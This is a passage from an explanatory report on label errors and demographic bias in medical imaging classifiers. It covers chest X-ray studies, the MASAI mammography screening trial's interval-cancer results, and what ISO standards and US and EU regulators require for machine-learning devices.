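Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raise this objection, among others, in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. In CheXpert, the share of women with no finding ranges by ethnicity from 7% to 9% above the age of 40 and from 14% to 21% below it. Developers can correct for such differences, for example by adjusting thresholds. They can't correct in the same way for doctors who overlook disease more often in one group, because the same image then gets different labels depending on the patient's group. The main remedy for these labeling errors is to relabel the images.

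Their other objection concerns the test labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test labels have the same errors as the training labels. If doctors overlooked 30 of 100 diseased women and none of 100 diseased men, a classifier that had learned to overlook the same 30 women would make no apparent mistakes in either group. A classifier that found all 200 patients would appear to raise 30 false alarms among women. The test would therefore favour the biased classifier. This alone doesn't explain the published gaps, since it would give the underdiagnosed group more false alarms and the study found fewer. But it means the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the measured ones. The labels are also noisy in general. For "no finding" in CheXpert, the labelling program's F1 score against radiologists was only 0.76.

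Later work used better test labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels. They compared it with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images with expert labels. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists overall, but its miss rates differed more between demographic groups for the three findings the paper highlights. On a Spanish dataset, the gap between women and men exceeded five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap, 24 points, was for multiple lung nodules.

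This weakens the objection about test labels but not the one about prevalence, because Yang and colleagues used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise balanced accuracy. Some of their p-values, at around 10⁻¹⁰⁰, are also implausibly small for 666 images, probably because they treated repeated resamples of the same patients as independent data. HealthDay (2023) reports that the team of Glocker, one of the critics of the 2021 study, has since found racial and sex-related bias in another large chest X-ray model. Results from one hospital may not carry over to the next. MIT, describing a study in *Nature Medicine*, reports that gaps between groups reappeared when researchers applied models to patients from different hospitals.

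Miss rates can vary just as much with the type or stage of disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that lung lesions were over-represented among the patients their classifiers missed, and fluid around the lungs was under-represented. If nine in ten cancers are large, a classifier that misses 5% of cancers overall but only 2% of the large ones misses 32% of the small ones, which are often the most treatable.

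Setting a separate limit on the miss rate for each group requires many verified cases. A limit of 5% needs at least 59 diseased patients per group, so a study that divides patients by two sexes and four age bands needs at least 472, and more if it also divides them by ethnicity or lesion type. In a group with only 16 diseased patients, a classifier that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of 17%.

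### What happens to patients after screening

A dataset labeled from readings marks a cancer that no reader saw as "healthy", but that cancer may cause symptoms a year later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a normal screening and the next scheduled one an interval cancer. Interval cancers include disease that no image label recorded, but their number is not an exact count of misses, because some were visible on the earlier image and others grew afterwards.

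The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers as its main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

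Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

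The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper limit was below 1.20. It did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming the observed 12% reduction.

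The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Based on the published figures, radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones would otherwise have been found after the two-year follow-up, or never. Earlier detection may help some of these women, but others may have been overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosis affects the interval cancer count less, because a harmless tumour rarely causes symptoms that bring a woman to a doctor.

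Results were again weaker than average for some women. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Gommers and colleagues also found that the gain in sensitivity did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

MASAI tested a screening workflow, not a noise-robust training method. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results provide little evidence about a classifier that clears patients on its own. They also can't show whether handling label errors differently would have changed the number of missed cancers. A cheaper study could test this by running an ordinary network and a noise-robust one on the same archived mammograms, at thresholds that give the same number of false alarms, and counting how many later interval cancers each would have flagged.

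### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Expected cost combines the same two elements, as Haimerl and Reich recognise in their work on risk-based evaluation. A miss rate alone measures neither the severity of harm nor its probability, which also depends on how many patients are diseased and whether a doctor catches the mistake. Under the standard, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must show that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

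In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, guidance on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning, excluding large language models and generative AI. In the final draft, ISO (2026) advises manufacturers to set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results don't influence them. For a noise-robust classifier, that would mean deciding how many misses are tolerable before comparing training methods. ISO also recommends in the draft that the people who assess risk know how good the data are and what they mean in clinical practice.

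The guidance is less specific about label errors. The draft requires test data to be separate from training data, but a random split meets that condition even if both parts contain the same mistakes. According to NSF's review, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the published text has a table of hazards that covers data quality, but it doesn't develop measures of annotation reliability or methods for choosing a sample size.

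In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and the Canadian and British regulators issued guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data, reference standards should be based on the best available methods, and patients should represent the intended population. The principles are not binding and set no maximum miss rate.

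The European Union's AI Act goes further on data, as its 2024 text requires the training and test data of high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most medical devices with AI count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed these requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation also allows hospitals that use high-risk systems, and not only the manufacturers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could then check whether its classifier misses disease more often in some groups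 of patients.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Requirements specific to AI would then become part of the ordinary assessment of medical devices.
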